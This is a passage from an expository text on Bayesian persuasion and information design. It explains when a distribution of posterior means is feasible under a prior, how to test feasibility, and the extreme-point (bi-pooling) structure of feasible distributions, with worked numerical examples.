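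The construction needs a source of randomness that is independent of the state, an assumption that economists usually leave unstated. Without it, a given state would always produce the same message. In the three-state case, "low" and "high" could then only separate 0 from the rest (estimates 0 and 2/3), 1 from the rest (1/3 and 1), or 1/2 from the two ends (1/2 both times). Estimates of 1/4 and 3/4 would be impossible.

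A theorem in *Martingale Transports and Monge Maps* (2022) implies that a signal may need to randomize only at individual states with positive prior probability. Elsewhere, the message can be a fixed function of the state. For example, let the state be uniform and let the candidate distribution put probability 1/2 on each of 1/3 and 2/3. Arieli and colleagues produce it with a signal that sends "low" for every state up to 1/3, and with probability 1/4 for higher states. A signal with no randomness produces the same distribution if it sends "high" for states between 5/12 and 11/12 and "low" for all others. More than one signal is possible here because I_G is strictly below I_F between 0 and 1. In the three-state case, I_G and I_F touch at 1/2, which allows only one signal.

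The theorem extends beyond [0,1] to states with any finite mean, but it is not useful for a state whose mean is undefined, as with the Cauchy distribution. *Martingale representations without finite or well-defined mean* (2026) shows that such a distribution can be coupled in Strassen's sense with any other, so the condition no longer excludes anything.

### Who proved what

Economists credit this theorem to several people, partly because the early versions answered different questions. Armbruster reports that Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya proved the coupling result in 1929 for variables with finitely many numerical values, and that Sherman extended it to vectors in 1951.

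Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, reached the result through statistics. In Arieli and colleagues' description of his version, an underlying quantity is either "yes" or "no", and the "state" is the probability that someone assigns to "yes" after seeing one signal. The question is which distributions of that probability can result from *garbling* the signal, meaning adding randomness to its messages without consulting the underlying quantity again. The setup applies to any state between 0 and 1, because any such number can be the probability of a yes-or-no event. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof and removed the restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. Strassen's 1965 paper derived the result again from a more general one.

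Rothschild and Stiglitz brought the equivalence into economics in 1970, in a theory of risk that did not involve signals. The statement about posterior means came much later. According to Sinander, a 2014 working paper by Kolotilin states it without a complete proof.

Papers disagree about whom to credit for the characterization. *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* traces it to Strassen and to Blackwell's 1953 paper, while Arieli and colleagues call it Blackwell's theorem and cite the 1951 paper. Sinander argues that crediting Strassen makes no economic sense, because Strassen's theorem describes what is possible when one can choose the state as well as the signal. The set of feasible distributions is the same whether the state is chosen or given. The name "Blackwell's theorem" is also ambiguous, because Liang and most textbooks use it for the ranking of two signals by the full posterior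 beliefs they induce.

### Feasible distributions as convex functions

Gentzkow and Kamenica illustrate the theorem by plotting each distribution's integrated distribution function. With no disclosure, the posterior mean is always the prior mean μ, and the curve is max(x − μ, 0). With full disclosure, the curve is I_F. The feasible distributions correspond to the convex functions between these two curves.

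Every feasible G gives such a function. The slope of I_G at x is G(x), which never decreases, so I_G is convex. It is at most I_F by the theorem, and at least max(x − μ, 0) because the distribution that puts all probability on μ has the smallest area of any distribution with that mean.

Conversely, let c be any convex function between the two curves. Both curves are 0 at x = 0 and 1 − μ at x = 1, so c is too. Its slope is never negative, because c starts at 0 and cannot go below it. Its slope never exceeds 1, because c would then have to be below x − μ just before x = 1 to end at 1 − μ. Since c is convex, its slope also never decreases. The right-hand slope, with the value 1 at x = 1, is therefore a distribution function G whose integrated function is c. G meets the integral conditions, so some signal produces it.

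A corner in the curve marks an estimate that the receiver forms with positive probability, and that probability equals the change in slope. No estimates fall within a straight stretch. Where the curve coincides with I_F over an interval, the signal reveals every state in that interval exactly.

With a uniform prior, the lower and upper bounds are max(x − 1/2, 0) and x²/2. The curve for the above-or-below report is zero up to 1/4, has slope 1/2 from there to 3/4, and has slope 1 after that. It touches the upper bound at the cutoff, x = 1/2. A signal that reveals the state half the time and otherwise sends a blank message has the curve halfway between the bounds. More generally, the average of any two convex functions between the bounds is also a convex function between them. The sender can produce it by choosing one of the two corresponding signals with equal probability and telling the receiver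 which one was chosen.

Kolotilin, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, had already described the same region in terms of payoffs. Their receiver acts or does not act, and acting yields the state minus a cost r, like buying at the price r. With posterior mean M, the expected gain before the message arrives is

U(r) = E[max(M − r, 0)] = I_G(r) + μ − r.

Adding the straight line μ − r to Gentzkow and Kamenica's curves gives the payoff curves. The lower bound holds because the buyer can ignore the message, and the upper bound holds because no signal is worth more than knowing the state. For any fixed plan of which messages to buy after, the buyer's expected gain is a straight line in the price r. The buyer uses the best plan at each price, so U is the maximum of these lines and is therefore convex.

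For a uniform state and a price of 0.3, the buyer's expected gain is 0.2 with no information, 0.225 with the above-or-below report, and 0.245 with full information. Under any signal, the buyer's payoff is a convex function of price that lies between the no-information and full-information payoffs. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016), the later version of the paper, proves the converse, that any convex function between these bounds is the buyer's payoff at each price under some signal. The function also identifies the distribution of estimates, since its slope at a price r is minus the probability that the buyer buys at that price.

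### When the state is yes or no

If the state is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, F equals 1 − μ everywhere between 0 and 1, and I_F is the straight line (1 − μ)x. For any candidate G on [0,1] with mean μ, I_G is convex and has the same endpoints as this line, so it never rises above the line and only the mean needs checking. The prosecutor's candidate has I_G(0.5) = 0.2, against I_F(0.5) = 0.35 for the prior. Any other distribution on [0,1] with mean 0.3 is also feasible.

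When the prior puts some probability strictly between 0 and 1, I_F lies below the straight line. With the three-state prior, I_F(1/2) is 1/8, while the line is at 1/4. The estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 have an area of 0.15 there, which is below the line but above I_F, so they are infeasible even though they have the right mean. For every such prior, some distribution with the right mean is infeasible, because an estimate that is always 0 or 1 is ruled out, as it was for the uniform state.

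## How is a candidate distribution tested against a given prior?

A candidate G is feasible under the prior F when G and F have the same mean and I_G never exceeds I_F. The test has three steps.

1. Compute the two means. If they differ, the candidate is infeasible.
2. Compute the two integrated distribution functions. I_F(x) is the average amount by which the state falls short of x. If the candidate gives probability g_i to each of finitely many values m_i, then I_G(x) is the sum of g_i × max(x − m_i, 0).
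3. Find the smallest value of the gap I_F(x) − I_G(x) for x between 0 and 1. The gap is zero at both ends, so its smallest value is never above zero. The candidate is feasible if that value is exactly zero and infeasible if it is negative.

These steps assume that F and G are known exactly; estimating them from samples would add sampling error. Step 3 covers infinitely many values of x, but usually only a few need to be checked.

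### Where to look

The slope of the gap at x is F(x) − G(x). At a low point inside the range, the gap stops falling and starts rising, so F crosses G from below. If both distribution functions are continuous, these crossings are the points to check.

Suppose the prior is continuous and the candidate takes n values. As *Coarse Information Design* (2023) points out, the candidate's integrated function I_G is then made of straight pieces with a kink at each value. Between neighboring values I_F is convex, so the gap I_F − I_G is convex too, and any low point lies where F(x) = G(x). A low point cannot lie at a candidate value, because G jumps up there and the slope of the gap drops. So at most n − 1 points need checking, those where F(x) equals g₁, g₁ + g₂, and so on.

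Shah, Amin and Jaillet (2023), in *Information Design for Hybrid Work under Infectious Disease Transmission Risk*, state the same rule in terms of quantiles. Their planner gives workers information about the risk of infection, and the workers decide whether to come to the office. If the n lowest estimates have total probability t, the sum of g_i × m_i over them must be at least the contribution of the lowest share t of states to the prior mean. Checking this for each n is enough because, as a function of t, the candidate's quantile area is made of straight pieces and the prior's is convex, and a straight piece lies above a convex curve whenever both of its ends do. This argument does not require the prior to be continuous.

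With a uniform prior on [0, 1], the lowest share t of states contributes t²/2 to the mean. *No Extra Signals Needed* (Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026) uses the resulting inequalities as necessary conditions, which is all its proof requires. By the lemma of Shah and colleagues, these conditions are also sufficient.

For example, let the estimates be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The mean is 0.5, as required. The lowest estimate contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the mean, and the lowest 30% of states contribute 0.3²/2 = 0.045. The two lowest estimates contribute 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18, and the lowest 60% of states contribute 0.6²/2 = 0.18. The candidate is feasible, and the second comparison holds with equality.

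When the prior has finitely many states, the gap needs to be checked only at those states. Between them F is flat and G can only rise, so the gap's slope cannot increase and the gap cannot fall below the smaller of its values at the two neighboring states. For the prior with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 on 0, 1/2 and 1, a candidate on [0,1] with mean 1/2 therefore passes if I_G(1/2) is at most 1/8. Estimates that are uniform between 1/4 and 3/4 have I_G(1/2) = 1/16, so some signal produces them.

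### Two equally likely estimates

In the uniform example, an estimate that equals 1/2 − d or 1/2 + d with equal probability has mean 1/2 for every d. Between the two estimates, G equals 1/2, and F(x) = x reaches 1/2 at x = 1/2, so that is the only point to check. At that point I_F is 0.125 and I_G is d/2, so the candidate passes exactly when d ≤ 1/4.

| d | Estimates | I_G(1/2) | Gap at 1/2 | Variance | Result |
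|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.0278 | Feasible, with slack |
| 1/4 | 1/4 and 3/4 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.0625 | Feasible, just |
| 0.28 | 0.22 and 0.78 | 0.140 | −0.015 | 0.0784 | Infeasible |

Estimates of 0.22 and 0.78 are therefore impossible, although their variance is below the prior's 0.0833. The variance check wrongly allows every d between 0.25 and about 0.289.

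A candidate can pass a variance comparison and still be infeasible, because variance measures only the total gap between the curves I_F and I_G. When the means agree, the area between the curves, counted as negative where I_G is higher, equals half the difference between the two variances. For d = 0.28, the gap rises to 0.024 at x = 0.22, is negative between about 0.327 and 0.673, and reaches 0.024 again at 0.78. The positive parts outweigh the negative part, leaving a total of about 0.0025, but the candidate is infeasible because the gap must be nonnegative at every x.

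Variance gives the right ranking in some families. Rothschild and Stiglitz accept the economist James Tobin's argument for comparing risks by mean and variance when the distributions differ only by a shift and a uniform stretch. The pairs 1/2 ± d are stretched versions of each other, so a larger variance within this family means a more spread-out distribution. The uniform prior is not in the family, so comparing its variance with a pair's does not show that the pair is feasible.

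A separate result confirms the limit of 1/4. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023) show in *Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling* which pairs of estimates a signal can produce from a continuous prior. If the state is uniform on an interval, the two estimates must lie on either side of its midpoint and be at most half its length apart. Here the estimates are 2d apart and the interval has length 1, so d can be at most 1/4.

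A candidate distribution with two estimates can be tested by finding the cutoff c for which the states below c average exactly the lower estimate. The message with that estimate can't be more likely than the event that the state is below c. A more likely message would have to include states above c, and there wouldn't be enough low states to bring its average back down. The states above c must therefore average at least the higher estimate. With a uniform state and estimates of 0.22 and 0.78, the cutoff is 0.44 and the states above it average only 0.72, so the pair is not feasible. High states are more common under the prior F(x) = x². The states below 1/2 then average 1/3 and the others average 7/9, so 7/9 is the highest estimate that can accompany 1/3.

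The two estimates can have different probabilities. If they lie u below and v above 1/2, the lower one must have probability v/(u + v) to match the prior mean. Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that the first of their inequalities then reduces to u + v ≤ 1/2, the same limit on the distance between the estimates. Estimates of 0.1 and 0.55 are therefore feasible, but 0.1 and 0.65 are not.

### What a binding point means

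The condition *binds* at a point x strictly inside the range if I_G(x) = I_F(x). When it binds, no message can mix states from both sides of x.

A message that mixed states below x with states above x would make I_G(x) strictly smaller than I_F(x), which is also why 0 and 1 had to stay apart under the three-state prior. A state exactly at x can count on either side.

For d = 1/4, the condition holds with equality at 1/2, so the estimate must be 1/4 for every state below 1/2 and 3/4 for every state above. For d = 1/6, the inequality is strict everywhere inside the range, so more than one signal produces the estimates 1/3 and 2/3.

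A binding point also splits the test in two. The candidate with estimates 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 binds at 0.6, so every state above 0.6 leads to the estimate 0.8 and every state below it leads to 0.2 or 0.4. The lower part can be tested separately, as a problem with a state uniform on [0, 0.6] and two equally likely estimates. These estimates are 0.2 apart, within the limit of 0.3, so the signal can be chosen in more than one way below 0.6 but in only one way above it.

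Beiglböck, Nutz and Touzi (2015), in *Complete Duality for Martingale Optimal Transport on the Line*, study binding points for the couplings in Strassen's theorem and call them barriers. They also prove that only barriers restrict which estimates can be paired with which states. If a set of estimates and a set of states lie between two neighboring barriers and each has positive probability, some coupling pairs estimates in the first set with states in the second. For signals, this means that when d = 1/6, some signal gives the estimate 1/3 to some of the states above 0.99.

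### The same test as a set of decisions

The payoff curves of Kolotilin and colleagues turn the third step of the test into a comparison of decisions. For every cost k that someone might pay to receive the state, it requires

E[max(M − k, 0)] ≤ E[max(θ − k, 0)],

where M is the posterior mean. For no cost can a person do better with the estimates than with the state itself.

At a cost of 1/2, a person who knows the uniform state earns 0.125 on average. A person with equally likely estimates of 1/2 ± d would earn d/2, which is two-thirds of that amount for d = 1/6, all of it for d = 1/4, and 112% of it for d = 0.28, which no signal can achieve. At a cost of 0.3, however, a person with the estimates 0.22 and 0.78 would earn 0.24, less than the 0.245 from knowing the state. Only costs between about 0.327 and 0.673 show that the candidate with d = 0.28 is infeasible.

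With estimates of 1/4 and 3/4, the constraint binds at 1/2. A person whose cost is 1/2 decides as well as someone who knows the state, because each message reveals which side of 1/2 the state is on. A person whose cost is 0.3 still makes mistakes, because the estimate 1/4 covers states up to 1/2, including some above 0.3.

Decisions with more than two options, which Curello and Sinander include in their version of the comparison, add no further requirements, just as checking the kinked utility functions was enough to cover every risk averter. Suppose a firm can do nothing, build a small plant that earns θ − 0.3, or build a large one that earns 2θ − 0.9. Its best payoff is max(θ − 0.3, 0) + max(θ − 0.6, 0), the sum of the payoffs from two threshold decisions with costs 0.3 and 0.6. If neither threshold decision is worth more with the estimates than with the state, the firm's choice isn't either.

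Comparing buyers' costs does not establish that the means are equal. Under the uniform prior, whose mean is 0.5, an estimate that is always 0.4 satisfies the inequality for every k. At k = 0, the inequality ensures only that the estimates are not too high on average. An owner who can sell at price k gains max(k − θ, 0), which averages I_F(k) under the prior. The same comparison for sellers at k = 1 ensures that the estimates are not too low on average. Checking the inequalities for buyers and sellers at every price is therefore a complete test, and the means need no separate check.

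### Finite supports and linear programs

With finitely many states and estimates, a linear-programming solver can search for the signal directly, using the equations in Armbruster's proof with the joint probabilities p_ij as unknowns. Ten estimates and 100 states give 1,000 unknowns and 120 equations, whereas the test based on quantile areas needs only nine comparisons. The linear program is worth the extra work when one wants the signal itself as well as whether one exists.

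It is also useful when the candidate is only partly specified. In the linear program of Shah and colleagues, the planner does not fix the estimate after message i but only requires it to lie between a lower limit a_i and an upper limit b_i. Multiplying by the probability of the message keeps the requirement linear:

a_i × Σ p_ij ≤ Σ θ_j p_ij ≤ b_i × Σ p_ij,

where each sum runs over the states j.

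A continuous prior must be made finite before it can go into such a program. Shah and colleagues do this by cutting the range into equal intervals and moving the probability in each interval to its lower end. This suits their purpose of finding a nearly optimal signal and bounding the loss, but it lowers the prior mean. With five intervals, the mean of the uniform prior falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so every candidate with the correct mean would fail the first step.

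A test can use two other approximations to the prior, which keep its mean and err in known directions. Moving the probability in each interval to the average state in that interval gives a contraction of the prior, so any candidate that passes against it is feasible under the true prior. Splitting the probability between the ends of the interval, in proportions that preserve the mean, gives a spread of the prior, so any candidate that fails against it is infeasible. With a uniform prior and five equal intervals, the area under the CDF up to 1/2 is 0.12 for the contraction and 0.13 for the spread. A candidate that puts equal probability on 1/2 − d and 1/2 + d is therefore feasible for d up to 0.24 and infeasible for d above 0.26. Finer intervals narrow the undecided range.

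The quantile version of the test avoids the approximation. If the probabilities g_i and the products g_i × m_i are the unknowns, the left side of each inequality is linear and the right side is convex, so the candidates that pass form a convex set, even with infinitely many states. Candogan and Strack (2021), in *Optimal Disclosure of Information to Privately Informed Agents*, likewise derive a convex program with finitely many unknowns for a single receiver with finitely many actions.

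### Unbounded ranges

Rothschild and Stiglitz proved their theorem only for bounded ranges. They left the whole real line open, expecting "a host of delicate convergence problems of little economic interest". Beiglböck and colleagues work on the whole line and assume only finite means. They replace I_F(x), the area under the distribution function up to x, with the average distance E|θ − x|, which equals 2 × I_F(x) plus the mean minus x. When the means agree, comparing average distances gives the same result as comparing areas.

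With no upper end, there is no last point at which to require equality. As x grows, the gap approaches the mean of G minus the mean of F, so one has to compare the means directly. After that, a candidate with finitely many values needs the same n − 1 checks as before.

An unbounded candidate needs more care, because a violation may lie far out in a tail. Suppose the state is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the candidate has a double-exponential distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/2. This candidate is infeasible, even though the means agree, its variance is half the prior's, and the gap is positive for every x between −2.5 and 2.5, a range that contains almost 99% of states. At a cost of 2.5, the estimates would earn 0.0017 on average and knowing the state would earn 0.0020. At a cost of 3, the estimates would earn 0.00062, more than the 0.00038 from knowing the state. The normal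 density shrinks like e^(−x²/2) and the double-exponential density like e^(−2x), so the inequality fails at every cost above about 2.65. Checking a grid from −2.5 to 2.5 would miss this, so the tails have to be compared by formula.

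## What are the simplest feasible distributions, and which signals produce them?

Under almost any prior, infinitely many distributions of posterior means pass the test, so a sender looking for the best one cannot compare them all. The sender can limit the search to the *extreme points* of the feasible set, which are the feasible distributions that are not a mixture of two other feasible distributions.

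### Why extreme points are enough

Suppose a sender earns u(m) when the receiver's posterior mean is m. If the distribution G gives probability g_i to the posterior mean m_i, the sender's expected payoff is the sum of g_i × u(m_i). This payoff is linear in the probabilities, so if G is an even mixture of two distributions, its payoff is the average of theirs. At least one of the two is therefore as good for the sender as G.

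For example, let the state be uniform on [0,1] and let the estimates be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. This distribution passes the quantile test. Its quantile function integrates to 0.09 over the lowest 30% and 0.29 over the lowest 70%, compared with 0.045 and 0.245 for the state. It is also a mixture, which a sender can produce by using a signal that leads to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal chances 60% of the time and revealing nothing otherwise. For any function u, either always using that signal or always revealing nothing does at least as well as the mixture.

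Concluding that some extreme point is best also requires the feasible set to be convex and compact. It is convex because mixtures of feasible distributions are feasible. Compactness means, roughly, that a sequence of feasible distributions cannot approach an infeasible one. The set is compact because the integral conditions are weak inequalities, which still hold in the limit. *Bauer's maximum principle* then guarantees that a linear payoff reaches its maximum at an extreme point, provided that u is upper semicontinuous, meaning that u(m) is never below the limit of its values at nearby points. This condition fails when a seller faces a buyer who refuses to buy when indifferent. The seller then wants the buyer's estimate to be just above the price, and may have no best choice.

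By Choquet's theorem, every feasible distribution is a mixture of extreme points, possibly infinitely many. Kleiner and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that any property shared by all extreme points and preserved by mixing therefore holds for every feasible distribution. In their 2026 overview, Kleiner and colleagues prove the feasibility theorem the same way as their theorem about spreads, by finding a signal for each extreme point and mixing those signals.

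### At most two estimates in each interval

Kleiner and colleagues (2021) and Arieli and colleagues (2023) independently characterized the extreme points when the prior is continuous. Each extreme point comes from a signal that reveals some states exactly and sorts the rest into separate intervals. If the state is in one of these intervals, the receiver learns which one and forms one of at most two estimates. Arieli and colleagues call such a distribution *bi-pooling*.

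Within each interval, the estimates have the same total probability and the same mean as the prior. A single estimate must be the average state in the interval. If there are two, the sender has some freedom in choosing them, but they must pass the test for two estimates, applied to that interval alone. The mean then fixes their probabilities.

Arieli and colleagues illustrate this with a signal that reveals every state up to 0.1 and every state between 0.6 and 0.8. States above 0.8 all lead to the estimate 0.9, and states between 0.1 and 0.6 lead to 0.2 or 0.4. If the state is uniform, the interval from 0.1 to 0.6 has mean 0.35, so a quarter of the interval's probability must go to the estimate 0.2 and three quarters to 0.4. The two estimates are 0.2 apart, which is within the limit of 0.25, half the interval's length.

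An extreme point can have more than two estimates in total, but no more than two in each interval. Under a uniform prior, the constraint binds at 0.6 for the candidate with estimates 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Two of its estimates are in one interval and one is in the other, so it is extreme. For the candidate with estimates 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the constraint binds nowhere inside the range, so all three estimates share one interval and the candidate is not extreme.

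*The Extreme Points of Fusions* (Kleiner, Moldovanu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar structure for extreme points with finitely many estimates when the state consists of several numbers.

### Why three estimates are too many

Suppose I_G is strictly below I_F throughout the inside of an interval, and G puts positive probability on three estimates there. Moving a little probability from the middle estimate to the outer two, in proportions that keep the mean, gives a new distribution. Starting again from G and moving the same amounts from the outer estimates to the middle one gives another. If the amounts are small enough, I_G does not exceed I_F after either change, so both new distributions are feasible. G is their average, so it is not extreme.

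In the example, moving 0.1 of probability out of the estimate 0.5 changes the three probabilities to 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35. Moving 0.1 into it changes them to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Both distributions pass the test. Arieli and colleagues also handle continuously distributed estimates, by moving probability among three small clusters instead of three points. With only two estimates in the interval, any change in their probabilities would change the mean, so no such move exists.

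To show that every bi-pooling distribution is extreme, suppose that a bi-pooling G is the average of two feasible distributions, G₁ and G₂. Because G₁ and G₂ are feasible, their integrated functions never exceed I_F. The average of those functions is I_G, so both equal I_F wherever I_G does. G₁ and G₂ therefore reveal the same states as G and agree with it on the probability and mean of each interval. Every estimate that occurs under G₁ or G₂ also occurs under G, because G is their average. G has at most two estimates in each interval, and the interval's probability and mean determine their probabilities, so G₁ and G₂ both equal G.

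The 2026 overview gives a shorter proof that uses the curves directly. On an interval where I_G lies below I_F and touches it only at the two ends, the curves have the same slope at those ends because I_G can't cross I_F. I_G therefore leaves I_F along one tangent line and rejoins it along another. Let t₁ be the point where I_G departs from the first tangent, and t₂ the point where it joins the second. If I_G had a kink between t₁ and t₂, it would be the average of two other convex curves below I_F, one slightly higher at the kink and one slightly lower, so it would not be extreme. A curved stretch fails for a similar reason, so an extreme I_G must be straight between t₁ and t₂. The curve then has at most three straight pieces on the interval, and its kinks at t₁ and t₂ are the two estimates.

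Raising the curve at a kink is the same as moving probability outward from that estimate, so the two proofs rest on the same idea. Working with curves also makes it easier to add constraints. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (Augias and Uhe, 2025) recovers the 2021 result and extends it to distributions that must be both a contraction of one given distribution and a spread of another, as when a sender has to disclose a minimum amount of information.

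### Each one is the only best choice for some sender

Arieli and colleagues prove that the list of candidates cannot be shortened further, because every bi-pooling distribution is the unique optimum for some continuous payoff function.

The estimates 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 show how the construction works. Let p(m) = max(m − 0.6, 0), which is a buyer's gain at the price 0.6. Let the sender's payoff u(m) be p(m) minus the distance from m to the nearest of the three estimates. For any signal with posterior mean M,

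E[u(M)] ≤ E[p(M)] ≤ E[p(θ)] = 0.08.

The first inequality holds because u is never above p, and the second because no signal is worth more to the buyer than knowing the state. The candidate reaches 0.08 because it gives the estimate 0.8 with probability 0.4, with a gain of 0.2 each time. Any distribution that reaches 0.08 can use only the three estimates, because u is below p everywhere else. It must give 0.8 probability 0.4, and the mean then requires probability 0.3 for each of the others, so the candidate is the only distribution that reaches 0.08.

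In general, p is convex. It is straight on every interval where the signal pools states and strictly convex wherever the signal reveals the state. Here we choose a sender's payoff to fit a given distribution, which is easier than finding the best distribution for a given payoff.

### Many signals behind one distribution

In the earlier example, the state is uniform and the posterior mean is 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. This distribution is extreme, with the whole range as its single interval. Arieli and colleagues use it to show that a sender may need two estimates in one interval. If the sender's payoff is 0 at 1/3 and 2/3 and negative at every other estimate, this distribution is the only optimal one.

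No single cut-off produces both estimates, 1/3 and 2/3. The states below the cut-off average 1/3 only if it is at 2/3, but then the states above it average 5/6. With a cut-off at 1/3, the states above it average 2/3, as required, but those below it average 1/6.

However, a signal that is "low" on a band of states works. It is the mirror image of the earlier signal without randomness for this pair, with "low" between 1/12 and 7/12 and "high" otherwise, so the lowest twelfth of states get the better message. The band has length 1/2 and midpoint 1/3, so the remaining states must average 2/3.

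The mirror image of the earlier lottery also works. It always sends "high" for states above 2/3 and sends "high" with probability 1/4 for lower states. The states that lead to "low" are spread evenly between 0 and 2/3, so they average 1/3, and "low" has probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

Many other signals produce the same distribution. *Explainable Information Design* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one that sends "high" with probability equal to the state. The average state after "high" is then the integral of θ² divided by the integral of θ, which is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. The faulty above-or-below report gives the same distribution if it is wrong one time in six. Arieli and colleagues also give a version with four intervals, which is the accurate above-or-below report except that the lowest 4.4% of states get "high" and the highest 4.4% get "low".

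| Signal | Chance of "high" in each state | Random? | Does a higher state always have at least as good a chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band | 0 between 1/12 and 7/12, 1 elsewhere | No | No |
| Above or below 1/2, with the ends swapped | 1 below 0.044 and between 0.5 and 0.956, 0 elsewhere | No | No |
| Cut-off at 2/3 with a lottery below it | 1/4 up to 2/3, then 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Chance equal to the state | θ | Yes | Yes |
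| Above or below 1/2, wrong one time in six | 1/6 below 1/2, 5/6 above | Yes | Yes |

All five give the same distribution of estimates, so on average a receiver who acts on the mean is equally well off with each, and so is a sender who cares only about the receiver's action.

The band and the lottery both work for any feasible pair of estimates and any continuous prior. The band is found by shrinking the interval that runs from the bottom of the range to c, the cut-off below which the states average exactly the lower estimate. As the lower end rises and the upper end falls, keeping the average the same, the interval's probability falls continuously to zero, so at some point it equals the required value. In the uniform example, the band runs from x to 2/3 − x and has length 1/2 when x = 1/12.

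The lottery signal keeps the cut-off c but sends "low" below it only with a constant probability, chosen to give that message its required frequency, and sends "high" otherwise. For example, the prior F(x) = x² has mean 2/3, so the estimates 1/3 and 3/4 must have probabilities 1/5 and 4/5. States below 1/2 average 1/3 and have probability 1/4, so the signal sends "low" in those states with probability 4/5.

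Bands can also produce distributions that are not extreme. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) extends the idea to every feasible distribution with finitely many estimates. Its signals involve no randomness, and for any two messages, the states that lead to one either surround those that lead to the other or lie entirely to one side of them. For the estimates 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, one such signal gives 0.3 for states between 0.15 and 0.45, 0.7 for states between 0.55 and 0.85, and 0.5 for all other states.

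When the prior is continuous, a sender producing an extreme point can choose between signals only in the intervals with two estimates. Everywhere else, the distribution determines which estimate each state leads to.

### Why a regulator might care which signal it is

The people or firms that a signal describes may care a great deal about differences that do not affect the receiver. Arieli and colleagues mention credit ratings, where a bank may sue the rating agency if its rating is lower than that of a bank with riskier assets. A rating rule that sometimes rewards lower quality also gives banks a reason to take unnecessary risks. Under the band signal, a bank with quality 0.1 could improve its message from "low" to "high" by reducing its quality to 0.05.

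Chen and colleagues give an example in which a school's students have grade averages spread uniformly between 0 and 100. One company hires students whose expected average is at least 80, and a less attractive company hires those between 40 and 80. The school earns 1 for each student at the better company and 0.9 for each at the other. Its best policy is to give an A to students above 77.5 or below 2.5 and a B to everyone else. Students with an A then average exactly 80 and those with a B exactly 40, and the school earns 0.925 per student. Chen and colleagues do not expect any school to adopt this policy.

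The lottery version gives an A to everyone above 80 and to one in sixteen of the students below 80, chosen at random. It produces the same two averages, and no student can gain by doing worse. But a student with 79 may get a B while a student with 20 gets an A, so the rule is fair only in the chances it gives students.

Chen and colleagues doubt that a sender can credibly commit to a random signal. If the grading rule is deterministic, an auditor who sees a student's record and grade can detect a single violation. Under the lottery, either grade is possible for a student below 80, so the auditor can detect violations only by comparing grade frequencies across many students.

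A regulator could require a signal to be non-random and to keep states in order, which means using only cut-offs. Arieli and colleagues show that such signals produce only distributions with a single estimate in each interval, which excludes the pair 1/3 and 2/3. Chen and colleagues calculate that cut-offs alone give these two estimates a combined probability of at most 2/3, however many messages the sender uses, whereas the band or the lottery gives them a combined probability of 1.

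Chen and colleagues prove that, for any payoff function with values between 0 and 1 and any continuous prior that covers the whole range, the best cut-off rule earns the sender at least half as much as any signal with the same number of messages. For a uniform prior, Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that the guaranteed share is exactly 1/2 with two messages and 2/3 with three or more. The loss is often much smaller. For example, the school's best cut-off rule, which gives an A from 80 upward and a B below, earns 0.92, 0.005 less than the optimum.

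### Priors with finitely many states

The theorem about two estimates per interval requires a continuous prior. If a single state has positive probability, I_F has a kink there, and I_G can touch it without having the same slope. For example, a prior could put probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 on the states 0, 1/2 and 1. I_G for the estimates 1/4 and 3/4 then touches I_F at the state 1/2, where I_G has slope 1/2 and the slope of I_F jumps from 1/4 to 3/4.

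Whitmeyer and Whitmeyer (2019), in *Mixtures of Mean-Preserving Contractions*, consider priors with finitely many states. If there are n states, every feasible distribution is a mixture of feasible distributions with at most n estimates each.

Their proof uses a table with a row for each state and a column for each message, and each entry is the probability of that message in that state. In their example, the states 0, 1/2 and 1 have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and four messages lead to four different estimates.

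| State | Estimate 1/6 | Estimate 1/2 | Estimate 3/4 | Estimate 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Multiplying a column by a constant changes how often its message arrives, but not what the receiver believes after it. Four columns with only three rows are linearly dependent, so some columns can be scaled up and others down while every row still adds up to 1. Continuing in one direction eventually reduces a column to zero, and continuing in the opposite direction eliminates a different column.

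Here, one direction eliminates the estimate 3/4 and leaves 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 with probabilities 3/8, 1/10 and 21/40. The other eliminates 5/6 and leaves 1/6, 1/2 and 3/4 with probabilities 1/5, 1/3 and 7/15. Using the first signal with probability 4/7 and the second with probability 3/7 reproduces the original distribution. The same method reduces a signal with more messages, one message at a time.

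An extreme point therefore has at most n estimates, but a distribution with n estimates need not be extreme. In the example, the distribution on 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 has an integrated function of 0.125 at the state 1/2, below the prior's 0.15. This slack allows a little probability to move in either direction between the middle estimate and the outer two, so the distribution is a mixture of other feasible distributions.

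Whitmeyer and Whitmeyer conclude that n messages are always enough for a sender whose payoff depends only on the posterior mean. Some senders need all n, because full disclosure is the only optimal choice when the payoff is strictly convex in the posterior mean, and it produces n different posterior means.

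## Which feasible distribution is best for a sender?

A sender who earns u(m) when the receiver's posterior mean is m wants the feasible distribution G that maximizes E[u(M)], where M is drawn from G. If u is upper semicontinuous, some extreme point of the feasible set is optimal. There are usually infinitely many extreme points, though, so the sender needs a way to find a good candidate and a proof that no feasible distribution does better.

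### Convex and concave payoffs

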